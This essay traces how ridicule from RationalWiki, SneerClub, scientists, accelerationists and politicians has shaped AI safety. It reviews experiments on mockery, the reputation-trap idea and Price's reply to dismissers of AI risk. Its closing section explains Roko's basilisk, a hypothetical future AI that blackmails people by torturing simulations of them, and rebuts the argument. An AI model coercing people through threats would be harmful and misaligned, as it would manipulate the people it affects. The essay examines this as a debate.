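# How ridicule from outside critics has shaped AI safety

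## Who has mocked AI safety, and for what?

AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI systems, ranging from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to people losing control of machines that can outthink them. Critics have mostly mocked those who worry about the extreme end of that range, which they call existential risk, or x-risk. The term means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about x-risk argue that AI systems may one day surpass people at nearly everything, that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers want, and that a failure might leave no chance to try again. They were easy to laugh at in the field's early years, because no such system was close to existing and the few people who worried about it had other unusual interests. Since about 2010, wiki editors, forum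 posters, scientists, journalists, investors and politicians have all mocked them.

### Where the field came from

The early field grew out of one small charity and a couple of blogs. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had dropped out of high school, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It set out to build a "friendly" AI that could improve itself. By 2023–24 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and they turned to policy and public warnings.

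In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and reused his old posts as its first content, according to a history on the EA Forum. These essays, the "Sequences", taught probability and the psychology of bias, and many of them led on to AI. The first readers came largely from the mailing lists of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. Some also put their hopes in cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. From 2010 Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* attracted a different group of readers. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through it. A newcomer could therefore encounter the case for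 AI risk alongside cryonics, Harry Potter fan fiction and Yudkowsky's own views on quantum mechanics.

The rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong and related blogs, soon overlapped with effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Of effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong; by 2020 the share was 8.2%, as other routes opened. Effective altruism brought AI safety donors and an association with global health charity, a respectable cause. The essayist Sheon Han recalls in *Rat Traps* (2024) that a reader of the rationalist blogs could watch the present AI industry take shape "frame by frame", including the group that became the AI company Anthropic.

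### Ridicule and its neighbours

Ridicule is criticism that works mainly by making its target look laughable, whether or not it also contains an argument. A poster on SneerClub, a forum that exists to mock the rationalist community, once conceded that keeping an advanced AI to human purposes would be hard, but put the problem in the same class as guaranteeing every nation fair access to the space elevator, which nobody is building. The joke depends on the argument that advanced AI was too remote to plan for.

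Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) satirises AI safety through an invented story whose targets readers can recognise. One character promotes his blog, "Overpowering Falsehood dot com", and gives his IQ as 160. A Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project persuades a billionaire to hand over his fortune by promising a godlike machine that will make him immortal. Five billion dollars go on padded salaries, and the billionaire dies disappointed.

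Some hostile critics condemn without trying to amuse. In a 2019 article in the art journal *Third Text*, for example, Ana Teixeira Pinto linked a well-known LessWrong thought experiment and an ethno-nationalist blog founded by a LessWrong participant to a new form of fascist ideology.

Civil criticism states its target's view fairly and argues against it without mockery. The best early example is the 2012 assessment of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. He found that the institute argued its case poorly, relied on tiny probabilities of huge consequences, lacked support from working AI researchers and avoided testing its claims. He also saw little reason for its members to believe they were more rational than other people. He concluded that donating to the institute at that stage would work against the institute's own goals. His assessment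 became the most popular post in LessWrong's history, and he later backed away from much of it.

These categories overlap. The article *LessWrong* on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that debunks pseudoscience, lists Karnofsky's objections soberly, then makes the same criticism in a more mocking tone, calling this "approximately the worst thing you could say about a charity". Han, a former fan, argues carefully for most of his essay. He complains of recycled jargon, a narrow reading list and overlong essays, and he thinks the community is turning into a fandom, which he considers tamer than a cult. But he also writes that he reaches for an EpiPen when he meets another blog post announcing its "epistemic status".

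### RationalWiki

RationalWiki, the oldest of the groups that have mocked AI safety, began in a quarrel unrelated to AI. Andy Schlafly, an American conservative who taught home-schooled teenagers, was appalled when a pupil dated events "BCE" instead of "BC" and named Wikipedia as her source. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A conservative's answer to Wikipedia* (2007), this led him to start a rival encyclopedia, Conservapedia. In April 2007 a doctor, Peter Lipson, tried to add evidence against a supposed link between abortion and breast cancer to its breast cancer article. Administrators questioned his credentials and blocked him. He and several other contributors left and started RationalWiki, which opened on 22 May.

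RationalWiki's editors criticised creationists, homeopaths and conspiracy theorists, and their house rules call for a "snarky point of view", meaning humour and sarcasm to keep the articles from being dull. They took the same tone with LessWrong, mocking cryonics, Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics and the habit of coining new words for old ideas. For example, LessWrong used "requiredism" for what philosophers have long called "compatibilism", the view that free will can coexist with determinism. "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good", the editors wrote. But the article, *LessWrong*, is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. It praises the site's clear explanations of bias, its users' charitable giving and their willingness to change their minds when they meet a good argument. The editors advised people to read the original researchers, such as Daniel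 Kahneman.

A summary on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work on AI, lists critics' complaints about the rationalist community. They call it a cult led by Yudkowsky and tie it to neoreaction, an anti-democratic political movement. They also bring up its transhumanism and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. The word "cult" became so closely associated with LessWrong that search engines began to suggest it as a related term. Some users responded by writing "phyg" instead, which is "cult" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.

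### SneerClub

Reddit has a group of forums for mocking bad scholarship. By the mid-2010s, posts about Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept appearing in several of them, especially r/badphilosophy. The posts did not always fit, so some regulars made a separate forum for them, called Sneer Club. LessWrong's wiki entry *Sneer Club* dates the forum to 2016 but quotes a sidebar slogan that reads "since 2015".

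The name SneerClub echoes a comment by Yudkowsky, who was trying to explain why a fan fiction forum disliked his Harry Potter story. He described a "Sneer Club" as "people who enjoy getting together and picking on designated targets" and guessed that such clubs attract bullies. He also guessed, wrongly, that RationalWiki had started as a sneer club against homeopathy. SneerClub's founders put the whole comment in their sidebar. A SneerClub member once made a point similar to Yudkowsky's guess about bullies, telling a newcomer that any forum built around making fun of a group, even a group that deserves it, will attract more than its share of people who are hostile by temperament.

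Newcomers often asked what the forum was for, and the replies give a fair idea of who used it. A former psychology student had enjoyed LessWrong's essays on bias until he came to think Yudkowsky was renaming textbook ideas and presenting them as discoveries. A graduate student from a working-class European family, whose rationalist girlfriend had introduced him to the site, found its Silicon Valley libertarianism alien. Others included a quantum information physicist and a computer scientist disgusted by what he considered the butchering of his field. One member estimated that Marxists were more common there than in the general population, but far from a majority. Several members had been keen readers of Slate Star Codex, the blog psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013, which drew away much of LessWrong's audience. One still thought the rationalists had good aims and wanted to learn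 what had gone wrong so as not to repeat it. People who chose to reply in a thread aren't a representative sample, but the former insiders matter because their mockery came from having read the material.

They mocked rationalists mainly for confident amateurism, and after that for their politics. One member joked that rationalist discussion ranged from "Nazi to Nazi-curious". In LessWrong's own 2016 survey, however, 28 of 3,060 respondents (under 1%) called themselves neoreactionary, and Yudkowsky has strongly rejected the movement. But much of the complaint was about what rationalist forums were willing to discuss politely, which a survey of labels can't settle. The critics also mocked AI risk itself as guesswork. One poster argued that the probabilities were made up, that intelligence might be a bundle of trade-offs rather than a single quantity that can be increased, and that a clever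 machine might still lose to human numbers and logistics.

SneerClub's members mostly wanted to vent. Its current home has the rule "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." When a member suggested a clearer description to attract more people, another asked in mock horror whether he was trying to "grow the movement". Members have never completely followed the rule against debate. In one thread, an engineer planning a career in AI safety or animal welfare politely asked why the regulars thought existential risk was charlatanry. He got several long, serious answers and ended up leaning towards global health and other more immediate problems. In late 2025 another poster did something closer to amateur auditing than sneering, working through the tax filings of about a dozen rationalist and effective altruist organisations.

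In 2023 the forum also opened on awful.systems, an independent site that archives the Reddit threads. The Reddit version later became active again, and the two now describe each other as twins. The newer one promises to hurl "ordure at the TREACLES", a pun on TESCREAL, a label critics use for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and related movements. Its moderators ban "race scientists". It is small, with about 970 readers in autumn 2024 and about 1,250 in spring 2026, when 23 of the 25 threads on its front page had fewer than forty votes. Some of its targets still read it closely. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called giving up the forum the most exciting recent development in his life.

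### Scientists, ethicists, accelerationists and politicians

Scientists and essayists reached larger audiences. They mostly thought that clever people were wasting their time on AI safety, and several wanted that time spent on existing problems. The philosopher John Gray described belief in a coming technological "singularity" as a secular version of Christian redemption, and others called it "the rapture for nerds". In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following year the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk describing superintelligence as an idea that eats smart people, and SneerClub members were still recommending it to newcomers years later.

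AI ethics critics study present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Among the best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who popularised the TESCREAL label in 2023. These critics regard talk of extinction as a grandiose distraction that flatters the firms building the technology, and they want more regulation, aimed at present harms. Their writing is more often hostile than funny.

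Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, spread online from 2022 under a name that parodies effective altruism. Its supporters want AI built as fast as possible and call people who expect catastrophe "doomers". Outsiders sometimes confuse the two camps. Han notes that some critics treat the rationalist blogs as leading unwary readers to e/acc, even though e/acc mocks the rationalists.

Investors and politicians were the last group to mock AI safety, and they had the most power to act on their views. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the first among them, said that the smartest people he knew in AI regarded the "scaremongering coming from people who don't work on AI" as "lunacy". In 2023 he published a manifesto that listed existential risk among the slogans of technology's enemies. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about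 safety" would not win the AI future. Both men wanted AI to be built faster and with fewer rules.

RationalWiki's progressive editors put Andreessen's "lunacy" remark at the top of their article *Roko's basilisk*, though they wanted to protect the public from cranks and he wanted to protect an industry from interference. People in AI safety have had to answer both kinds of critic at once, and an answer that reassures one, such as a call for strict regulation, can seem to the other to prove the charge.

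### Timeline

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Roko posts his thought experiment on LessWrong and Yudkowsky deletes it. Egan publishes *Zendegi*. |
| 2012 | Karnofsky assesses the Singularity Institute. A *New York Observer* reporter writes that the name "rationalists" makes the group harder to dismiss as a doomsday cult. |
| 2013 | Alexander starts Slate Star Codex, and much of LessWrong's audience follows him. |
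| 2014 | *Slate* brings the basilisk to a general audience. The television series *Elementary* airs a murder mystery about a group that fears AI. |
| 2015–16 | Ng makes his Mars comparison. SneerClub opens on Reddit. |
| 2019 | Pinto's essay appears in *Third Text*. Tom Chivers publishes *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book about the rationalists. |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism spreads online. |
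| 2023 | SneerClub opens on awful.systems. The TESCREAL label gains currency. Andreessen publishes his manifesto. |
| 2024 | Han publishes *Rat Traps*. |
| 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris. Several people whom RationalWiki had covered sue its parent foundation for defamation, and it settles by agreeing to delete their articles. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. |
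| 2026 | The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* comes out, after a SneerClub poster has judged from the trailer that it is "critihype", criticism that feeds the hype. In November LessWrong and RationalWiki are both still running. |

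## What does ridicule do to beliefs, speakers and onlookers?

Ridicule can affect people who hold the mocked belief, people who watch and people who tell the jokes. Psychologists have tested all three groups in experiments using conspiracy theories, comedy routines and rude online comments. None of the experiments described here concerned AI, but they give a rough idea of how strong the effects are. Sociologists and philosophers have described how small effects could build up until a whole subject becomes embarrassing to study.

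### Believers

Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, tested mockery directly. In late 2014 they recruited 813 Hungarian internet users and kept the 709 who listened to every recording in full. Everyone first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly exploiting Hungary, and rated their agreement with its main claims. Each person then heard one of four other recordings, chosen at random. One gave facts and figures against the theory. Another mocked people who believe such things, including those who think lizard men run the world. A third asked for sympathy with the groups the theory blamed, and the last was a weather forecast. Afterwards everyone rated the claims again.

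Ridicule reduced belief slightly. Belief fell by a Cohen's *d* of 0.11 among people who heard the ridicule and 0.13 among those who heard the facts. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. On a scale from 8 to 88, a fall of 0.11 is about three points. The facts group's final scores were lower than the weather forecast group's by a *d* of 0.27, and the ridicule group's were lower by 0.20, though the ridicule result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). The appeal to sympathy had no reliable effect.

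The experiment probably overstates how well ridicule changes beliefs. The mocking speech attacked the same logical flaws as the factual one, so its listeners heard arguments along with the jokes. Orosz and colleagues also measured belief immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the change lasted even a week. Their listeners didn't risk their reputations or friendships by giving up the theory, as many people in AI safety would by giving up theirs.

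Later work suggests that mockery is less effective. A Scientific American summary of research on changing conspiracy beliefs listed mockery and appeals to empathy among the least effective arguments, though that pairing matches Orosz's recordings so closely that it may be partly the same evidence counted again. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of former conspiracy believers, suggests that ridicule may make people defensive where a calm argument would not. In *Just the facts*, a study of AI chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, the effect disappeared only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence. If the same holds for jokes, a joke that contains no argument should change few minds.

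Many people think that attacking a belief makes its holders cling to it. This idea owes much to a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested for the same reaction in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 contentious issues, and found no correction that produced it. Researchers still find small adverse effects from some other methods. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, for example, reports that short videos warning people about manipulation made some viewers more willing to share certain manipulative posts. Wood and Porter's result is good evidence against the claim that contradiction by itself hardens people's beliefs, but it can't settle what happens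 when ridicule is added, because they tested only corrections.

### Onlookers

Most people who see a joke about AI doom have no firm opinion on the subject. Leslie Janes and James Olson studied people in roughly that position, who watch someone else being ridiculed, and called the effect they were looking for "jeer pressure". In *Is It You or Is It Me?*, they describe two experiments they first published in 2000.

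In one experiment, participants watched eight minutes of stand-up comedy. Some saw a comedian tell cruel jokes about another man, some saw him tell the same jokes about himself, and the rest saw jokes with no victim. All of them then rated how funny some cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings by "previous participants". Janes and Olson had invented these ratings, giving the funniest cartoons the lowest marks. People who had watched another man being mocked stuck closer to the false ratings than the others did. They also played a ring-toss game more cautiously, standing either so near the peg that they could hardly miss or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing.

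The second experiment replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which either the clumsy instructor or his assistant joked at the instructor's expense. The results were the same. Participants who heard the assistant's jokes were also quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated" on a screen, a sign that rejection was on their minds. This statistically explained their fear of failure but not their conformity. Janes and Olson suggest that they may simply have wanted not to stand out.

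Watching ridicule did not make people less creative in either experiment, although Janes and Olson had predicted it would. A later experiment, with gentler jokes in a lesson on haiku, found that people became *more* creative after watching a professor laugh at himself, while jokes about someone else made no difference. Rating cartoons a few minutes after a video is also very different from choosing a research career. Still, the participants would never meet the people on the tape and had no reason to fear them. A student who watches a professor laugh at a colleague's worries about AI has more to lose, and could learn to keep quiet without changing her mind about AI.

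Rudeness may also affect what onlookers believe. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The “Nasty Effect”*, showed Americans a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but may pollute water. Everyone read comments making the same points for and against it. The researchers added insults for half the readers, so that one commenter called anyone who missed the benefits an idiot and another called people stupid for ignoring the danger to fish. *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* (Brossard and Scheufele, 2013), an article for the press, puts the number of participants at 1,183, while *Trolls win* (UW-Madison, 2013), the university's press release, gives 2,338.

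Supporters and opponents of nanotechnology differed more over its risks after reading rude comments than after reading civil ones, and highly religious readers were more likely than less religious ones to see danger after reading the rude version. The researchers had picked nanotechnology because few people knew much about it, which makes it a fair stand-in for AI risk in about 2014. But the finding did not hold up well when a Zurich team repeated the experiment with 162 people in *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), adding nuclear power as a second topic. The team found no effect for nanotechnology, and the effect it found for nuclear power depended on what people already thought. With so few participants split between two topics, the team could easily have missed a small effect, so the question remains open.

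A larger and more careful experiment tested how insults affect trust in the person insulted. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder, in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, registered their predictions in advance and showed 1,246 Germans social media posts by two invented scientists. Half saw the posts with comments that called the scientists ugly or asked which fake university had given them their degrees. On a five-point scale, average trust in the scientists was 3.65 without the comments and 3.39 with them (*d* = 0.32). People who already resented academic elites lost more trust than others.

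People who had seen the insults were just as ready to accept one scientist's claim that rising carbon dioxide threatens human nutrition, and they trusted scientists in general as much as before. Egelhofer and colleagues point out that participants encountered the claim later, separately from the insults, which may have protected it. They also compared insults with no comments at all, so civil criticism might have reduced trust in the scientists just as much. If the pattern carries over to AI safety, mockery should do the most harm where the public judges a subject by a few famous people.

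### People who tell the jokes

Mockery may persuade the mocker more than the audience. Janes and Olson review experiments in which hearing jokes about men or lawyers did not change listeners' opinions of those groups. But people who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, a common target of Canadian humour, then expressed more negative stereotypes about them than people who recited harmless jokes. They may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just said. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different target groups, but it suggests that a forum where members write the jokes could harden its members' views more than it sways passing readers.

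Humour also protects the joker. In a 1981 study, each member of a university class received one of three handouts about students who skipped their reading. Those whose handout mocked such students in cartoons did better on a surprise quiz than those who got plain insults or a gentle reminder. Janes and Olson suggest that a target can answer an insult with anger but looks like a poor sport for answering a joke that way. People in AI safety face this problem when they reply to a joke with a long, earnest essay.

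### How a subject becomes embarrassing

The experiments above study individuals over minutes. Scholars have looked at how professions work to explain how a whole subject can stay disreputable for decades.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn described one part of this, which he called boundary-work. It is the effort of scientists and others to mark some claims or people as outside proper science. Gieryn noticed that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they want to keep out. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on experiment when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he wanted to set scientists above engineers. Scientists doing boundary-work pick a trait that they have and the rival seems to lack. They repeat the contrast in public until it sounds obvious, and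 institutions then act on it by refusing posts, funds and space in journals. In Gieryn's example from Edinburgh, established scholars called phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, unscientific, and its leading advocate, George Combe, failed to get a university chair.

Ridicule helps with the middle of this process, because a good joke is easier to repeat than a theory of what science is. Critics quoted in the *Washington Post* in 2023 were doing boundary-work when they said that claims about extinction from AI sounded "closer to a religion than research". So was Andreessen when he dismissed those who worry about AI as people who don't work on it. This doesn't show that the critics were wrong, since a profession that never expelled anyone would fill up with nonsense such as phrenology. The danger is that the boundary remains after the facts change, because few people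 re-examine it.

In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Huw Price used cold fusion to explain why researchers stay away from a ridiculed subject. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and within months the subject was a joke. Price argued that it had fallen into a reputation trap, meaning that it was so widely laughed at that studying it damages a researcher's reputation. Ambitious scientists therefore avoid it. Those who remain mostly have little reputation to lose, and their positive results convince no one because taking them seriously is embarrassing. Outsiders then cite the lack of good work as proof that the subject deserves ridicule.

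Price thought cheap clean energy would be so valuable that even a small chance of cold fusion being real justified some serious checking, though he did not claim that it was real. Google later paid for a group of reputable laboratories to check, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. People whose ideas are ridiculed therefore can't use the reputation trap as evidence that they are right. But the episode also supports Price's practical point, because most scientists after 1989 relied on ridicule instead of checking, and it took outside money to get a respectable team to look again.

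Jeer pressure could produce such a trap because it makes people conform without persuading them. Once enough people laugh along to avoid being ridiculed themselves, nobody can tell how many of them privately have doubts.

Yudkowsky had earlier described a cause that needs no social pressure. In a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, he called it the absurdity heuristic, by which people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they are used to. Someone hears that a machine might outwit humanity, compares this with the machines she knows, finds no match except in films, and rejects the idea before considering any argument. This is usually a sensible way to save time, since most claims that sound absurd are false. It fails when the underlying rules differ from surface appearances, as they do in much of physics, and when people think about the distant future. In a companion post, Yudkowsky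 asked readers to imagine someone in 1901 hearing a list of wild predictions, some invented and some that came true. That person could not have told them apart by how absurd they sounded.

The heuristic and the reputation trap can both keep scientists silent, but they call for different remedies. In an anonymous survey, a scientist who finds AI risk absurd will say so, while one who fears for her reputation will admit to some interest. The first needs an argument or a demonstration, and the second needs respected colleagues who take the subject seriously. Yudkowsky's account was also convenient for him, since a person with a bad argument can tell himself that his critics are reacting to how strange it sounds.

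### When a field cannot discuss its own subject

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treated poor discussion of existential risk from AI as a danger in itself. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that the idea had first become popular as science fiction, and journalists' reliance on those stories put some academics off.

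Most of their list of risks concerns AI systems that people release by mistake, out of malice or in a race with rivals. They added the risk that people fail to assess and deal with the danger because they can't talk about it properly. This failure harms nobody on its own, but it makes every other accident on the list more likely. If researchers can't discuss whether a system is dangerous, they are less likely to notice the danger before they release it.

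Critch and Krueger describe four ways this could happen. Advocates could raise so many false alarms that listeners stop paying attention. The subject could become attached to a political party, as climate change has in the United States. Researchers could stop sharing their ideas because they come to see them as information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. Planning for powerful AI could also remind people so strongly of exciting films that they cannot take it seriously.

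Ridicule clearly draws on the false alarms and the films, though it is not on the list. People in AI safety can do much of this damage themselves, by exaggerating or being secretive. Critch and Krueger also cite evidence that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, which would mean that fear of looking foolish can distort even a field whose basic findings are well established. They propose monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly what they think, and whether the public and the experts agree. The argument in *ARCHES* doesn't depend on whether AI safety researchers have in fact hidden their views.

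### Price's reply to people who dismiss AI risk

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called such talk fearmongering and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, drawing attention away from present harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied that they had overlooked the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price had a stake in the debate, since he had helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk in 2012.

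He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending one real case home is far worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In each case, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof. If AI could kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger is a much worse mistake than wrongly investigating it, so people who want to dismiss it need a far stronger case than people who want to look into it.

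Price's idea can be written as a formula, though Price doesn't give one. Suppose investigating a warning takes resources worth *C*, the disaster would do damage worth *L*, and investigating would allow people to prevent it. Then investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability *p* of the disaster is greater than *C*/*L*. A larger *L* therefore justifies investigating less likely disasters.

Price's own example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard. Engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and a NASA official told them he was "appalled" by their advice. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill the whole species, Price suggests the acceptable risk should be no higher than commercial aviation's rate of roughly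 one serious accident per 10 million flights. With eight billion people at stake, even that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses AI risk therefore has to be extremely sure, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure when leading AI researchers disagreed with them.

But this reasoning seems to protect any claim that is frightening enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic unless his victim pays him five dollars. However unlikely the threat, the mugger can always raise the number of deaths until paying looks worthwhile. In the same way, a crank could demand an inquiry into any claim by making the supposed danger large enough.

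Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and gives two answers. One is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right, and not only about people already committed to worrying about AI. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that Critch and Krueger cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. Such figures are guesses, as SneerClub's posters would say, but someone who wants to set the risk aside needs a further reason to think that the true figure is below one in millions.

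Price also argues that people should weigh the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This test excludes the mugger and most cranks, but it would also have excluded AI safety in 2012, when few AI researchers supported it and Karnofsky could fairly list that among the Singularity Institute's weaknesses. A reputation trap makes the problem worse because it drives away the experts whose support would get a warning past the test. So Price's defence works much better for the field in 2023 than for its early years, when the mockery began.

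The rule is also easier to accept once it is clear that it only sets a low bar for examining a danger, and that an examination can end in dismissal. Before the Large Hadron Collider began work in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Plenty of people laughed, but physicists also did the calculations and pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without doing any such harm. That argument is strong enough to clear even Price's high bar, and nobody has yet found one like it for AI.

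The rule also doesn't favour any particular policy. Critch and Krueger note that safe, powerful AI might help to prevent other catastrophes, so an accelerationist could claim that delay is the grave risk and demand that this claim be held to the same low bar. Both claims would then deserve a hearing. Price's argument is therefore a good reply to people who joke to avoid examining AI risk, but not to critics who have examined it and remain unconvinced.

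### How to tell whether ridicule caused a change

Stories about the power of ridicule are often so appealing that people repeat them without checking. Orosz and colleagues repeat a famous one, which helped to inspire their experiment. In it, the activist Stetson Kennedy made the Ku Klux Klan's secret handshakes and passwords look silly in the 1940s, and recruitment fell to zero within two weeks. But Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who had popularized the story in *Freakonomics*, wrote in 2006 that Kennedy had embellished his role. The state of Georgia was also suing to revoke the Klan's charter in 1946, which might have put off recruits by itself. Claims that mockery changed AI safety need at least four checks.

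The most basic test is that the change must come after the ridicule, preferably soon after and among the people who were ridiculed most. LessWrong users' habit of writing "phyg" for "cult" passes easily, because nobody would have invented the code before outsiders began using the word against them.

Participants' testimony can strengthen the case that ridicule influenced them, especially if they wrote it down at the time or if it embarrasses them. Memories from years later are less reliable. Someone who dropped a bad argument may prefer to blame ridicule, while someone who stayed silent out of fear may prefer to remember being unconvinced. People may also not know why they conformed, so ridicule could have influenced them even if they don't report it.

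Rival causes are the hardest to rule out. After 2010, donors arrived, professional researchers joined, and AI systems became good enough to frighten people who had never heard of LessWrong. These developments changed AI safety enormously and had little to do with ridicule. The effects of civil criticism are especially hard to separate from those of ridicule, because civil and mocking critics often made the same complaint. Karnofsky and RationalWiki faulted the Singularity Institute in similar terms, so if its staff improved on those points, we can't simply credit RationalWiki. The best evidence comes from changes that only mockery would explain, such as avoiding a word just because people laugh at it.

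A historian also has to count the times when ridicule changed nothing. One who collects only the names and examples that people dropped after someone mocked them will conclude that ridicule always works. RationalWiki's editors made fun of LessWrong's habit of inventing words for old ideas, and in 2024 Han was still complaining about the jargon.

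## How did Roko's basilisk become the field's best-known story?

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that might torture people who had known about it and done too little to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for five years. The ban did far more than the argument to make the idea famous. Other users named Roko's idea after the basilisk because reading the argument supposedly put the reader in danger. The basilisk of European legend is a serpent that kills with a glance, and in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" it is an image that kills anyone who sees it.

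### What Roko argued

Roko was a prolific and respected contributor and an intern at the Singularity Institute. On 22 July, in jargon that outsiders could barely follow, he wrote about how donors could give everything they had to the institute without feeling guilty for neglecting their loved ones. His post the next day, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", took up the same problem and added the threat of punishment. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* explains the post's premises.

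The AI in Roko's argument is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed building an AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko assumed that such an AI would be utilitarian, meaning it would add up everyone's welfare and accept harm to a few people if that increased the total. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them would have wanted to exist sooner. It might therefore punish people who understood its importance but held back some of their money.

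Those people could be long dead by then, so the AI would have to build detailed simulations of them and torture those. This threat would frighten only someone who believes that an exact enough copy of her mind is her. Yudkowsky believes this, and so did many LessWrong users.

The strangest premise comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers a player two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Under the standard academic theory, she should take both, because her choice can't change what is already in them. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, she should take only the second box, because the being based its prediction on the same reasoning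 that produces her choice. If the being is right with probability *q*, a player who takes one box can expect *q* × $1,000,000, and a player who takes both can expect (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever *q* is above 50.05%.

Roko applied this reasoning across time. If a person today can predict what a future AI will do, and the AI can work out what she predicted, then its future actions can influence her now, even though nothing travels back in time. LessWrong users called such arrangements acausal trade. Another contributor had already described a version that uses threats, called acausal blackmail, in March 2010. The AI would have most reason to threaten people who had thought about the threat, since nobody else could respond to it.

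Roko also proposed a way for donors to avoid punishment. He accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A donor who bought a lottery ticket and committed to giving away the winnings would win and donate a fortune in some branch, so the AI would have no reason to punish her. Another user asked whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

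### Why the argument fails

The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices uses up resources and cannot change those choices. LessWrong commenters pointed this out immediately. A defender of the basilisk could reply that under timeless decision theory, the AI might have reason to carry out its threat anyway, because an AI known to keep its threats would have frightened more people into helping.

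But the same theory also applies to the person under threat. Suppose that the AI gains *b* if she gives in, that it loses *c* by punishing her if she refuses, and that she gives in with probability *p*. Then a policy of threatening her is worth *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c* to the AI. If she would always give in, *p* is 1 and the AI gains *b*. If she would ignore any threat, *p* is zero and the AI can only lose. An AI that can simulate her accurately would know this and would have no reason to threaten her. She therefore does best by being someone who ignores blackmail, just as she does best in Newcomb's problem by being someone who takes one box.

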